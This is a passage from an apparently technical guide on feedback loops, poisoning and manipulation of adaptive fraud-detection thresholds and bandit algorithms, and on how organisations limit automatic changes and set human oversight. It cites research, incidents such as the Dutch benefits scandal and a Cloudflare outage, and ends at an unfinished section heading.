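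The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the result as wrongful accusations and devastating financial consequences that disproportionately affected low-income families and minorities. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality, including as an indicator in the risk model, was unlawful and discriminatory.

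In 2021, Amnesty International described a discriminatory loop in which a self-learning model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often and then learned from the results. Such a loop is plausible because the tax authority selected which cases to check. But a model that uses nationality can discriminate from the start without any loop. To tell whether a loop made the discrimination worse, an investigator would need to run successive versions of the model on the same applications and see whether the extra risk assigned to non-Dutch applicants grew as the model's own selections entered the training data.

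Random checks and weighting could break this kind of feedback loop, but they wouldn't make it lawful to use nationality. They also wouldn't have prevented much of the financial damage, which came from demands that parents repay a whole year's benefits over small errors and from group fraud investigations outside the model.

### Tests for a live system

An organisation can look for feedback loops with a holdout, a small random share of cases that it handles independently of the model. It should set this up before deployment, because it can't collect the missing cases later. It should also record, for every case, whether a prediction affected the action or the label.

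#### Compare the model's stream with the holdout

The organisation should compare cases with the same score, since the model's ordinary stream contains a different mix of cases. In the phone-call example, suppose the segment has 2,000 payments a month and the processor skips the call for a random 100. If it finds 12% fraud in the holdout and 3% in the rest, the nine-point gap is nearly three times the standard error, so one month is probably enough to show that the calls change the outcomes.

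The same comparison works for reviewers. The processor can show them the scores for a random half of a sample and hide the scores for the other half. If they mark 44% of the first half as fraud and 30% of the second, the scores are influencing them.

This test misses changes in behaviour, because the same fraudsters send payments to both groups. It also does not cover cases that are exempt from the holdout, and it has little statistical power in small segments. With 100 payments a month instead of 2,000, a 5% holdout would contain only five. Fybish and Susnjak note that a holdout may be unethical in hospitals, because some patients would go without the benefit of the model.

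#### Track approvals and outcomes by segment

An overall average can hide a loop in one segment, so the processor should plot the approval rate, the recorded fraud rate and the holdout fraud rate for each segment. It should mark the date of every retraining and compare payments of the same age, since recent months always look safer.

| Pattern | Likely loop | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
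| Approvals keep falling while fraud in the holdout stays level | The model is learning from its own blocks or from reviewers who follow it | Staff have deliberately tightened the rule |
| Recorded fraud rises and falls after successive retrainings | A check prevents the fraud that triggers it | Fraudsters attack in waves |
| Fraud falls in one segment and rises in a similar one | Fraudsters have moved | The mix of merchants has changed |
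| Nothing changes | Possibly one that has already settled | There is no loop |

The last row shows the main weakness of this test, which is that a system at a bad stable point has level graphs, just as a healthy one does. Tracking also depends on how staff define the segments, and it can't separate a loop from ordinary drift without further evidence. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method called CheckerBoard that tries to separate them by deliberately giving some cases the wrong prediction and looking for changes in later data. That would be hard to defend for loans or medical care, but a processor could do something similar with decisions near its threshold, where mistakes do little harm.

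#### Compare models trained on different data

The processor can train the same type of model on three sets of equal size and test each on a later random holdout:

- payments from before the first model's deployment
- ordinary payments from after deployment, with whatever labels the system recorded
- random holdout payments from after deployment.

If the model trained on ordinary recent payments does worse than the one trained on the recent holdout, the system's own decisions have probably degraded its data. The processor should then repeat the comparison with weights. If weighting closes the gap, the problem was missing outcomes, as at Stripe. If a gap remains, the recorded labels may be wrong, and the processor should examine its reviewers and checks.

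The older data help show how much has changed in total. If the model trained on them performs worst, ordinary drift could explain this, so the result doesn't rule out a loop. If it performs best, the recent data are probably contaminated, because drift would normally favour newer data. The older data may also be contaminated. The Scottish admissions model's developers could not assume their older data were clean, because an earlier version of the model was already in use.

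This test takes more resources than the others, and a single pair of models can differ by chance. Repeating the training on several random subsets shows how much the results vary. The test also misses any loop that affects all three sets equally, such as a change in fraudsters' behaviour that began before the first model.

#### Change the rule for whole groups

An organisation has to randomise the rule across groups to measure how people respond to it, which none of these comparisons can do. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials for hospital models. Researchers randomly choose half of a set of wards or hospitals to use the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those in the other half. These trials are slow and costly, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

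A processor could run a smaller version by dividing its merchants into 40 groups, choosing 20 at random, and applying a slightly stricter threshold to those 20 for three months. It should keep a random holdout in every group so that it can estimate all attempted fraud, not just the fraud that gets through. If attempted fraud changes in the strict groups and not in the others, people are responding to the threshold. The size of the change gives a rough value for the response in the one-variable example, which gives some idea of whether repeated retraining will settle.

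The comparison can mislead if fraudsters move between groups. Suppose the strict and lenient groups start with the same number of fraudulent payments, and 100 a month then shift from the strict groups to the lenient ones. The strict groups now have 200 fewer a month than the lenient groups, although the total has not changed. The processor should therefore put merchants that attract the same fraudsters in the same group and check total fraud as well as the difference between the groups.

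## Limiting automatic changes and resisting manipulation

Fraudsters who know that a threshold adapts can try to influence how it adapts, as well as disguise their payments to pass it. An organisation can make this harder by protecting the data the algorithm learns from. It can also limit how far and how fast the threshold moves, which limits the damage from both manipulation and accidental faults, such as a broken data feed.

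### How an attacker can move a threshold

One way to manipulate an adaptive threshold is to supply harmless-looking cases. Suppose 100 of the last 1,000 payments in a group were fraudulent, a rate of 10%, so the example processor should start blocking the group. If a fraud ring makes 100 small purchases in the same group and pays for them properly, the recorded rate falls to 100 in 1,100, or 9.1%, and the group stays open.

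Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift a simple detector of attacks on websites. The detector uses the average of recent traffic as its centre and accepts anything within a fixed radius. The attacker sends requests at the edge, so each one passes and pulls the centre outwards, while ordinary traffic pulls it back. If the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic, the two effects balance when the centre has moved by ν/(1 - ν) of the radius, which is about 18% of the radius for an attacker sending 15% of the traffic.

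For 20 known attacks on real web traffic, the attacker had to control roughly 5% to 15% of the traffic before the detector would accept the attack. In a simulation of one attack, the formula put the limit at 15.2%, and the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. A busy processor's volume therefore gives it some protection, but a small segment has very little, because a few dozen payments can be 15% of its traffic. Earlier work had shown that a detector that never discards old data becomes exponentially harder to shift, but Kloft and Laskov found that one with limited memory, which it needs to follow drift, shifts in proportion to the attacker's effort.

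They recommend holding new data back, for example for a day, and switching off learning if the false alarm rate climbs. They would switch it off at 0.5%, compared with a normal rate of 0.1% in their tests. This works because a detector shifted towards an attack moves away from ordinary traffic, so it raises more false alarms. A payment threshold that relaxes causes fewer false alarms, so the processor would need a different warning sign.

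The other method is to corrupt the reported outcomes. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammers regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as legitimate, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Attackers also use feedback to get a competitor's content penalised. Similarly, a merchant's rival could arrange false payment disputes so that a payment processor's software blocks the merchant's honest customers. Bursztein advises limiting how much training data any one user can contribute, and checking that feedback is authentic before penalising anyone because of it.

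Exploration data need extra protection. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) notes that dividing outcomes by their propensity also magnifies corrupted outcomes. One false report in the processor's 5% test counts as 20, and at a propensity of one in 10,000 it counts as 10,000. The processor should avoid very small propensities and not reveal which approvals were random.

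### Poisoned bandits, from 2018 to 2026

In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) gave an early measurement of how few altered outcomes can mislead a contextual bandit. They imagined a news site that updates its algorithm overnight. Before the update, an attacker who knows the algorithm gets into the site's systems and can edit the recorded clicks. The attacker wants the site to show one type of reader the article that the algorithm rated worst for them.

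The experiment used records of 8,000 visits to Yahoo's front page as the data to poison, with 20 articles to choose from, and attacked three types of reader.

| Type of reader | Clicks altered | Share of all records | Later visits where the choice of article changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 82 | 1.0% | 54% |
| In between | 9 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 19 | 0.2% | 50% |

All three attacks succeeded. The percentages make the task look easier than it was, because every alteration added a false click to the target article. If each article had about 400 of the 8,000 records, the attacker changed between 2% and 20% of that article's records. The last column suggests that a site could defend itself by comparing its choices before and after the update. It would notice a change in half of them, but could mistake a change in 7.5% for normal learning.

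This attacker had the access of a dishonest employee or a successful hacker, so the obvious remedy is to control who can edit outcome records. Later attacks need less access. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) showed that an attacker who sees only a bandit's inputs and decisions can slightly alter the inputs and cause 2.8 times as much regret as earlier attacks did. How well such results carry over to payments is uncertain, because only a handful of studies have examined attacks of this kind on card-fraud detection, according to *FRAUD-RLA* (2025).

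Defences have improved as well, mostly by making the algorithm less sure of its estimates. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives the best known regret for a linear contextual bandit with ordinary noise as being on the order of

d√T + dC,

where d is the number of features, T the number of cases and C the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. With 10 features and a million cases, the first term is 10,000. If the attacker fully reverses 1,000 outcomes, the second term is also 10,000, so corrupting one outcome in a thousand can double the bound.

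In a simulation of 20,000 decisions, *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) compared a robust algorithm with an ordinary one. Without an attack, both lost 0.76% of the achievable reward. When an attacker corrupted 1,000 chosen cases, the ordinary algorithm lost 2.01% and the robust one 1.33%, so the robust algorithm avoided about half of the extra loss.

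The robust algorithm took a limit on total corruption as an input, which a processor would have to guess. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes the same assumption and explains that it helps because a fixed amount of corruption matters less as honest data accumulate. But an attacker who keeps sending 10% of the traffic keeps adding corrupted outcomes every month, so the honest data never dilute the attack.

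### When applicants adapt to the rule

Many people who try to influence a decision can distort the training data without intending to. If a loan applicant pays down a credit card just before applying to improve their chances, the bank then learns from features that no longer indicate what they used to. One-sided feedback makes this worse because the applicants nearest the cutoff have the strongest reason to alter their details, and those who succeed enter the bank's data.

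Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, proved that if a bank learns from everyone it accepts, and a constant share of them manipulate their scores, its estimates stay wrong however much data it collects. Their remedy is to raise the cutoff and learn only from applicants who score above it. Suppose lending is worthwhile at a true score of 600, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 20 points. With a cutoff of 620, nobody with a true score below 600 can qualify. Anyone who had to inflate their score to qualify would stop at exactly 620, because going further takes effort and gains nothing, so scores above 620 are not inflated.

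The cutoff is unfair to an honest applicant with a true score of 610, who must now inflate that score or be refused. The second part wastes data, and the waste grows quickly with the number of features. In the paper's model, features are spread evenly over a sphere. If applicants can move by half the sphere's radius, the bank gets usable data from about 6% of cases with 10 features and about 0.01% with 50.

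Harris and colleagues propose an alternative: accept everyone for an initial period, when nobody has a reason to manipulate, and then settle on a fixed rule. Regret grows faster under this approach, with the number of cases to the power of two-thirds instead of one-half, but it avoids the exponential waste. With 10 features and the same amount of manipulation, the formulas (ignoring constants) give lower regret for exploring first until there have been about a billion billion applicants. A bank might manage to accept everyone for a short period, but doing so would cost the payment processor $2.24 million a month, and more once fraudsters heard about it.

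*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) cites earlier work in which standard online learning algorithms cycle indefinitely and make unlimited errors when people manipulate their features, even though a perfect rule exists. It adds that a learner that pays for selected outcomes may spend the money on manipulated cases from which it learns nothing. Any exploration budget carries this risk.

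Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) found in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that keeping the rule secret can backfire, although Bursztein recommends giving attackers as little feedback as possible. When people can see the current rule, those who have no chance of passing leave their details alone. When they have to guess from past rules, they may alter their details anyway, so the decision-maker sees more misleading cases. In the worst case, the number of mistakes can grow by a factor equal to the number of profiles that people can disguise as the same one, or by a factor that increases with how long people remember old rules.

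That analysis assumes that the decision-maker learns the truth about everyone and that some rule is always right, so it doesn't settle the question for payments. Secrecy still slows fraudsters who test a system by trial and error. A processor can keep its scores private, but it should choose limits that would still work if the threshold became known.

### A permitted range and a maximum step

The simplest limits are an allowed range for the threshold and a maximum daily change. Suppose the illustrative processor lets its software raise the threshold from 9.1% to at most 14%, by up to 0.5 percentage points a day. The software could reach 14% in 10 days, 50 days before the 60-day outcomes from the first day's change are available. Spreading the rise over 60 days would limit each daily step to about 0.08 points.

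To see how much the step size matters, suppose an attacker has made payments in this range look safer than they are, and 30% of them are fraudulent. Each payment the processor approves costs it $46 more than blocking the payment would. About 1,000 payments a month fall within each percentage point of score, and the processor discovers the problem after 60 days.

| How the software loosens the threshold | Extra payments approved in 60 days | Loss |
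|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a day | 9,100 | $418,000 |
| 0.08 points a day | 5,000 | $229,000 |
| 1 point every 60 days | 2,000 | $92,000 |
| Straight to 14%, for a random 5% of payments | 490 | $23,000 |

The 0.08-point step nearly halves the loss, but the threshold still reaches the ceiling before the processor can learn from the outcomes. On day 60, the only 60-day outcomes come from the first step, which let through about three extra payments. To check every step before taking the next, the processor would have to wait 60 days between steps, and a rise of 4.9 points in one-point steps would take ten months.

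A range on the score also does not limit the number of payments. If a fraud ring sent 50,000 payments that scored 13%, and 30% were fraudulent, the processor would lose $2.3 million without exceeding its ceiling. The processor therefore needs a cap on the money at risk from approvals above the original threshold. If each of these approvals counts as the full $200 on the day it happens, a monthly cap of $50,000 allows 250.

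### Different limits for tightening and loosening

Slow steps are expensive when fraud really does shift. Suppose an attack makes 30% of the payments that score between 4.2% and 9.1% fraudulent, again with 1,000 payments a month per point. The threshold has to fall by 4.9 points. Once the processor has recognised the attack, it loses about $33,000 while the threshold falls at 0.5 points a day, or about $222,000 at 0.08 points a day. The slower step adds about $189,000 in losses, the same amount it saved in the first example.

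The processor can avoid this trade-off by letting the threshold fall faster than it rises. An approved fraud costs ten times as much as a blocked good payment, and evidence for tightening arrives sooner than evidence for loosening. If 30% of a group is fraudulent, about 19% will already have produced chargebacks after 30 days, which is twice the threshold. The absence of a chargeback after 30 days is much weaker evidence that a payment was good.

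However, when a processor tightens the threshold, it usually can't see whether the additional payments it blocks were legitimate. An emergency cut should therefore expire, for instance after 90 days, unless the processor approves a random sample of payments in the newly blocked range and finds that the fraud continues. The threshold also needs a lower limit, or an attacker could use false disputes to push it down until the processor blocked a rival's customers.

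An insurer that investigates fewer claims lets more fraud through and is less likely to find out. The software should therefore be able to increase investigations quickly, subject to staff time and the burden on claimants, but reduce them only slowly.

### Enough mature outcomes, then a staged release

Requiring a minimum number of outcomes stops the software from reacting to chance. The outcomes have to be old enough and come from payments that the change would affect. A rule could require 1,000 mature outcomes from payments within a point or two of the threshold, which would measure a 9% fraud rate to within about 1.8 percentage points. The rule should also limit how many outcomes can come from one card, device or merchant. If no card could supply more than five, the fraud ring in the first example would need 20 cards instead of one.

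A staged release is a cheap way to collect outcomes from above the current threshold. In the last row of the table, the software applies the full rise to a random 5% of payments. About 147 of the 490 extra approvals would be fraudulent, compared with 45 at a rate of 9.1%, so the result would be clear once the outcomes had matured. If the scores were right and the true rate was 11.6%, the trial could not reliably distinguish it from 9.1%, but that mistake would cost only about $5 a payment. The processor learns more about a large change by trying all of it on a few payments than by trying a small change on every payment. Fraudsters could still behave well during the trial and attack afterwards, so the caps have to stay in place.

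A staged release also catches faults that have nothing to do with fraud. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, described a failure involving an automatic update that skipped this stage. The company scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, its software generated a new file of features for the scoring model and sent it to the whole network. On November 18, 2025, a change in database permissions added duplicate features to the file, which pushed it past a limit of 200. Visitors saw error pages on the newer version of Cloudflare's software. The older version gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real people.

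Only part of the database had changed at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the staff initially suspected an attack. About three hours after the first errors, they restored most traffic by stopping the updates and inserting an old file by hand. According to Cloudflare (2026), by May 2026 the company was releasing such changes gradually, monitoring their effects and reversing them automatically. If the system can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one.

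Checks like these find problems that appear within minutes, such as a score of zero for everyone, but they would not reveal a threshold that is three points too lenient. A processor therefore needs a few hours at a small share of traffic to catch technical faults, and a few months to catch fraud.

### Comparison with a frozen baseline

Bursztein recommends comparing each newly trained model with the previous one and testing it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal cases before release. The first check catches sudden changes, but a gradual shift can pass it every time. Ten increases of about half a percentage point each look minor but together raise the threshold from 9.1% to 14%. The processor should also keep a frozen copy of the original model and threshold, run it on every payment, and record where its decisions differ from those of the current system.

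This comparison needs no extra traffic when the adaptive threshold is more lenient than the baseline, as in the earlier comparison of candidate thresholds. When the adaptive threshold is stricter, the processor has to approve a random share of the payments on which the two thresholds disagree. Drift will gradually make the baseline obsolete. A person should approve its replacement, because software that updates its own baseline can shift it along with the threshold.

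### Conservative bandits

Some algorithms build the baseline into the way they explore. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that wants to experiment but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Their algorithm must keep its cumulative reward above 1 - α times what the baseline would have earned by then, where α is the fraction it is allowed to lose.

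Suppose the processor's baseline threshold earns $1.90 a payment and α is 10%, so the algorithm has to average at least $1.71. Before each decision, it does the following:

1. It picks the threshold with the highest optimistic estimate, as in the earlier example with bonuses.
2. It adds up cautious estimates of what it has earned so far and of what this threshold would earn next.
3. It subtracts $1.71 for every payment, including the next one. The remainder is its safety budget.
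4. If the budget is zero or more, it uses the chosen threshold. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

Each payment under the baseline adds 19 cents to the budget. If the cautious estimate for a new threshold is $1.40, each payment under it uses 31 cents, so the algorithm can try it on about 38% of payments. Once further outcomes raise the cautious estimate above $1.71, the new threshold no longer uses any of the budget.

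A simpler method would use the baseline until it had accumulated enough reward to offset the worst possible losses from exploration, and then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that this can multiply regret by about 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With α at 0.1 and μ₀ at 0.5, the factor is 20. Their algorithm adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it, and they prove that some added regret is unavoidable. In simulations, it eventually did nearly as well as an algorithm with no safety rule.

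#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers the running total, so the algorithm can build up a loss budget over time and then lose it all at once. After a year on the baseline, the processor's algorithm would have a budget of about $2.3 million, which it could lose in a week without breaking the rule. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which the expected reward of every decision must be at least the required share of the baseline's. That prevents a sudden large loss but rules out many useful experiments. Resetting the budget each month would be a reasonable compromise.

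Wu and colleagues' main guarantee also concerns expected rewards, so the money actually received can fall short by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to actual rewards instead.

More importantly, the guarantee holds only if average rewards stay the same and the cautious estimates really are cautious. Shifts in fraud break the first condition, and an attacker who corrupts outcomes breaks the second. Wu and colleagues also analysed a version in which an opponent chooses the rewards of the alternatives, though the baseline's reward is still fixed. The reward given up to stay within the loss limit then grows with the square of 1/(αμ₀), so it quadruples when the permitted loss is halved. They did not know whether a better algorithm would avoid this.

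The algorithm is also designed for rewards that arrive before the next decision. With delayed rewards, the processor would have to count pending approvals at a cautious value to stay safe, which leaves less room to explore. The guarantee is also relative to the baseline, so if the original threshold wrongly blocks a good segment, an algorithm that always earns 90% as much can keep blocking it. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that a company can know its baseline's reward well and still know little about other actions, because its data come only from the baseline.

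### What automatic reversion can and cannot undo

Automatic reversion returns the system to an earlier version when a warning sign appears, such as a jump in the approval rate or a surge of early chargebacks. The software should restore the model, the threshold and the feature definitions together. It should also stop adapting until someone has found the cause, because otherwise it may relearn the same mistake from the same data.

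Reverting the threshold does not restore the outcomes lost while the wrong one applied. Suppose the software wrongly tightens the threshold to 4.2% for two months and then returns it to 9.1%. The processor has blocked about 9,800 payments that it would normally have approved, and it will never know which of them were good. The next model's training data will have a two-month gap in the range where the threshold is hardest to set. If the processor kept approving a random 5% of blocked payments throughout, it has 490 outcomes from that range and can weight them. If it didn't, it should mark the gap in its records so that nobody mistakes the absence of payments for a change in customers.

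After the processor reverses a loosened threshold, payments approved on that threshold's last day can still produce chargebacks four months later. If the software attributes those chargebacks to the restored threshold, it will tighten that one too, so it needs to match each chargeback to the threshold version in effect when the payment was approved. After an attack, false or planted outcomes also remain in the training data, so the processor has to remove them before retraining.

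## Deciding what people must approve

Someone has to choose the permitted range, the loss caps and the exploration budget before the software starts adapting. After that, an organisation can limit people to switching the software off, or require them to approve every threshold change or even every blocked payment. Requiring more approvals is not always safer, because people make mistakes and have limited time.

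### Reasons to involve people

An algorithm maximises the reward its designers wrote down. In the illustration, a wrongly blocked payment counts as a $20 loss whether the customer was buying a film ticket or medicine. A person can decide that blocking the medicine purchase is worse and exempt pharmacies from a stricter threshold.

People can also look for evidence that the software misses because of its own decisions. The algorithm gets no signal when a blocked segment becomes safe, but staff can notice a run of complaints or phone the merchants.

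An automatic change can also move costs from one group to another without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the software wants to lower the threshold from 9.1% to 7%, which would block about 2,000 more payments a month. Outcomes from that range show 12% fraud, so the change looks profitable. The payments come equally from two segments:

| Segment | Outcomes | Frauds | Fraud rate | Effect of blocking for a month |
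|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 500 | 100 | 20% | Saves $24,000 |
| E | 500 | 20 | 4% | Loses $11,200 |
| Both | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | Saves $12,800 |

A single threshold blocks honest customers in segment E because of the fraud in segment D. A person who saw the breakdown could block only segment D and save almost twice as much. A better model might find the same solution. But if segment E had 10% fraud, blocking it would be slightly profitable, and the reward function doesn't determine whether the processor should refuse nine honest customers to stop one thief.

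Some evidence from recruitment supports this case. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Human recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, and more deliberation made the lists fairer.

### Reasons to limit human approval

Fraud losses can build up while a threshold change waits for a committee's approval. The attack described in the last section costs the processor about $7,500 a day until the threshold falls. If the committee meets weekly, the average wait of three and a half days costs about $26,000.

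Reviewing all 20,000 blocked payments by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly 11 full-time staff. At $5 a review, this would cost $100,000. Reviewers who made no mistakes would recover good payments worth $160,000, but if they misjudged just 2.3% of the payments, the frauds they released would wipe out the gain.

Approval can also become a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator for its own institutions, gives several examples in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records with welfare claims and sent people debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking them, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. In Poland, advisers could override software that sorted job seekers into categories,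 but they had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### Four points of control

| Point of control | Decisions in the illustration | What people can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | Up to 20,000 a month | A payment the model has misread | Cost and reviewers' errors |
| Threshold changes | About four a month | A change with weak evidence or an unfair effect | Delay |
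| Permitted range and exploration budget | Perhaps one a quarter | Losses that are too large or fall on the wrong people | Too coarse to catch a bad change within the range |
| Power to stop | Rare, but at any hour | An attack or fault in progress | Someone has to notice it |

If each weekly proposal takes four hours to study, the staff spend 16 hours a month on proposals, about 1% of the time needed to check every blocked payment. They can therefore study each proposal much more closely than they could each payment, but a mistake about a proposal affects thousands of payments.

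The delay matters less if loosening and tightening the threshold follow different rules. Waiting a week to unblock a good segment of 1,000 payments a month costs about $2,100, so the processor can afford to have people approve any loosening first. The software can tighten the threshold at once, within its limits, and people can then decide whether to keep the change past its expiry date.

Setting the permitted range and the exploration budget mostly means deciding how much harm is acceptable and who should bear it. The person who approves them should therefore be accountable for customers and victims as well as for fraud losses.

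Any member of staff on duty should be able to freeze the threshold at the last approved setting without asking permission. If adapting the threshold earns the processor an extra five cents a payment, a needless one-day freeze costs about $1,700, much less than a day of the attack. Restarting should require approval, since staff have time to find the cause once the threshold is frozen.

Control over individual cases is the most familiar kind of oversight, but it has an inherent weakness. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, cited by the EDPS, pointed out that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't verify each step in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. This is an argument for asking people to judge the rule and its overall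 results.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two tests of control. The system should respond to people's reasons, and its behaviour should be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. When the threshold is wrong, a reviewer who handles single payments does not meet the second test, but the person who approved the threshold can, provided they had the evidence and the authority to refuse it.

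### Reviewing only the uncertain payments

A processor that reviews individual cases has to choose which ones to review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) analyses the kind of two-threshold scheme described earlier, in which people review only the cases that score between the thresholds. The organisation sets a review budget and looks for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within it.

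If every mistake costs the same, a faultless review of a case with probability p prevents an average of p or 1 - p mistakes, whichever is smaller, so the most valuable cases to review are those nearest 50%. The payment processor's mistakes have different costs, so a review saves an average of 200p or 20(1 - p) dollars, whichever is smaller. The saving is largest, about $18, for a payment at the 9.1% threshold. If the processor has enough staff only for reviews that save at least $10, it should review payments with probabilities between 5% and 50%.

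Murić and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive calls that are right. Reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. With no review, F1 would be about 0.88 for the same score distribution. For the illustrative processor, 20% of cases would be 200,000 payments a month, ten times the number it blocks.

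The simulation assumes calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. If reviewers misjudge a share e of both good and fraudulent payments, the average cost of a review rises from $5 to

5 + e × (200p + 20(1 - p)).

The range worth reviewing then shrinks quickly, mostly from the top:

| Reviews that are wrong | Approve below | Review between | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% and 75% | 75% |
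| 5% | 3.1% | 3.1% and 48% | 48% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.8% and 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 5.5% and 20% | 20% |

A processor should therefore measure its reviewers' error rate before it sets the two thresholds. It also needs to review a few random payments outside the range, because a miscalibrated model can be wrong about payments it scores at 95%.

### Asking for help when the algorithm is unsure

A score of 50% can mean that half of many similar payments were fraudulent, or that the model has hardly seen such a payment before. Two thresholds on the score can't tell these situations apart. Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, developed an algorithm that asks an expert in the second situation. It extends LinUCB, the bandit with a bonus for uncertainty, and does the following for each case:

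1. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the evidence so far, including both the rewards it has observed and the choices experts have made.
2. For each action, it finds the highest expected reward that any function in the set allows, and provisionally picks the action with the highest value.
3. It finds the lowest expected reward that the set allows for that action. The gap between the highest and the lowest is its uncertainty.
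4. If the gap is at least a set level, Δ, it asks an expert, takes the expert's action and learns from that choice.
5. If the gap is smaller, it takes its own action and learns from the reward.

MixUCB has three versions. In MixUCB-I the algorithm receives only the expert's choice, in MixUCB-II it also receives the outcome of that choice, and in MixUCB-III the expert estimates the reward of every action. MixUCB-I suits payments in one respect, because a reviewer's choice arrives within minutes, long before any chargeback. But the algorithm then learns what the reviewer believes, including any belief based on the score.

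In the new market from the LinUCB example, approving has an estimated value of -$10 and a bonus of $20 after three approvals, so the plausible values run from -$30 to $10. If Δ is $22, this $40 gap is too large and the algorithm sends the payment to a reviewer. If each review provides as much information as an approval, the gap falls to about $21 after ten reviews, and the algorithm starts to decide alone. If the estimate is still -$10, the highest plausible value is just above zero, so the algorithm approves two or three more payments at an average loss of $10 before it begins to block.

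#### The guarantee and the number of questions

Su and colleagues proved that when MixUCB acts alone, the expected reward of its action is at most Δ below that of the best action. The losses of $10 in the example are within the limit of $22. The guarantee requires the expected reward to be a linear function of the features and the true function to be in the algorithm's set. It does not cover the actions that experts choose.

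The number of questions is at most

10βd / Δ²,

where d is the number of features and β, which measures the size of the set, grows in proportion to d log T over T cases. The bound grows slowly with time: going from a million cases to a billion raises it by only half. But it is large to begin with. With 10 features, a million cases and β equal to d log T, a Δ of $22 (0.1 on the algorithm's scale from 0 to 1) gives a bound of about 1.4 million questions, more than one per case. A Δ of $110 gives about 55,000. The bound therefore can't tell the processor how many reviewers to hire if it wants a strict limit on losses.

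Su and colleagues also worked out when asking an expert is guaranteed to do no worse than plain LinUCB. The expert's average loss per question, including the cost of the advice, must be no more than about d/√T, which is $2.20 here if constants are ignored. A $5 review exceeds this limit on its own. MixUCB might still do better than LinUCB in practice, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

#### Results with simulated experts

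The experiments used simulated experts and ran for about 300 decisions each. The first used artificial data with three possible actions. Its expert for MixUCB-I and MixUCB-II was more likely to choose better actions but often made mistakes. If one action were worth 1 and the others zero, this expert would pick the best one only 58% of the time. MixUCB-I and MixUCB-II earned less in total than LinUCB because they followed this noisy expert. MixUCB-III, whose expert supplied the exact expected rewards, earned more than LinUCB. When deciding without the expert, all three versions avoided the very low rewards that LinUCB sometimes received. MixUCB-I stopped asking the expert after about 100 decisions, and the other two stopped after fewer than 30.

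MixUCB-I and MixUCB-II performed better than LinUCB on three real datasets, which covered a robot picking up food, heart disease and medical images. However, the simulated expert always gave the right answer in the two medical datasets. LinUCB was also at a disadvantage because rewards in the real data did not fit a linear formula well. These results show what a good expert can add, but not how a tired fraud reviewer would perform.

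#### When a confident algorithm stops asking

MixUCB assumes that the reward function never changes, so its uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and it queries people less often. This is a serious weakness for fraud detection, where drift makes new queries necessary. If a blocked market becomes safe, MixUCB may never send a query about it. In the illustration, blocking is worth exactly zero, so once blocking looks best, there is no gap between its highest and lowest values to trigger a query.

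*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar) describes a similar problem in medicine. A software assistant can accept a junior doctor's diagnosis, substitute its own, or ask a senior doctor, and it learns the correct diagnosis only when it asks. If a mistake is ten times as bad as asking, an assistant that minimises only the immediate harm asks when it estimates more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If it assigns 91% probability to a wrong diagnosis, it doesn't ask, and it can repeat the mistake with similar patients. The paper's algorithm also considers how much the senior doctor's answer would improve later decisions.

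A payment processor can add two simpler safeguards. It can send reviewers a fixed share of blocked payments, chosen at random, regardless of the model's confidence. It can also discard old evidence so that the model's uncertainty rises again in segments with no recent outcomes.

### How real overseers perform

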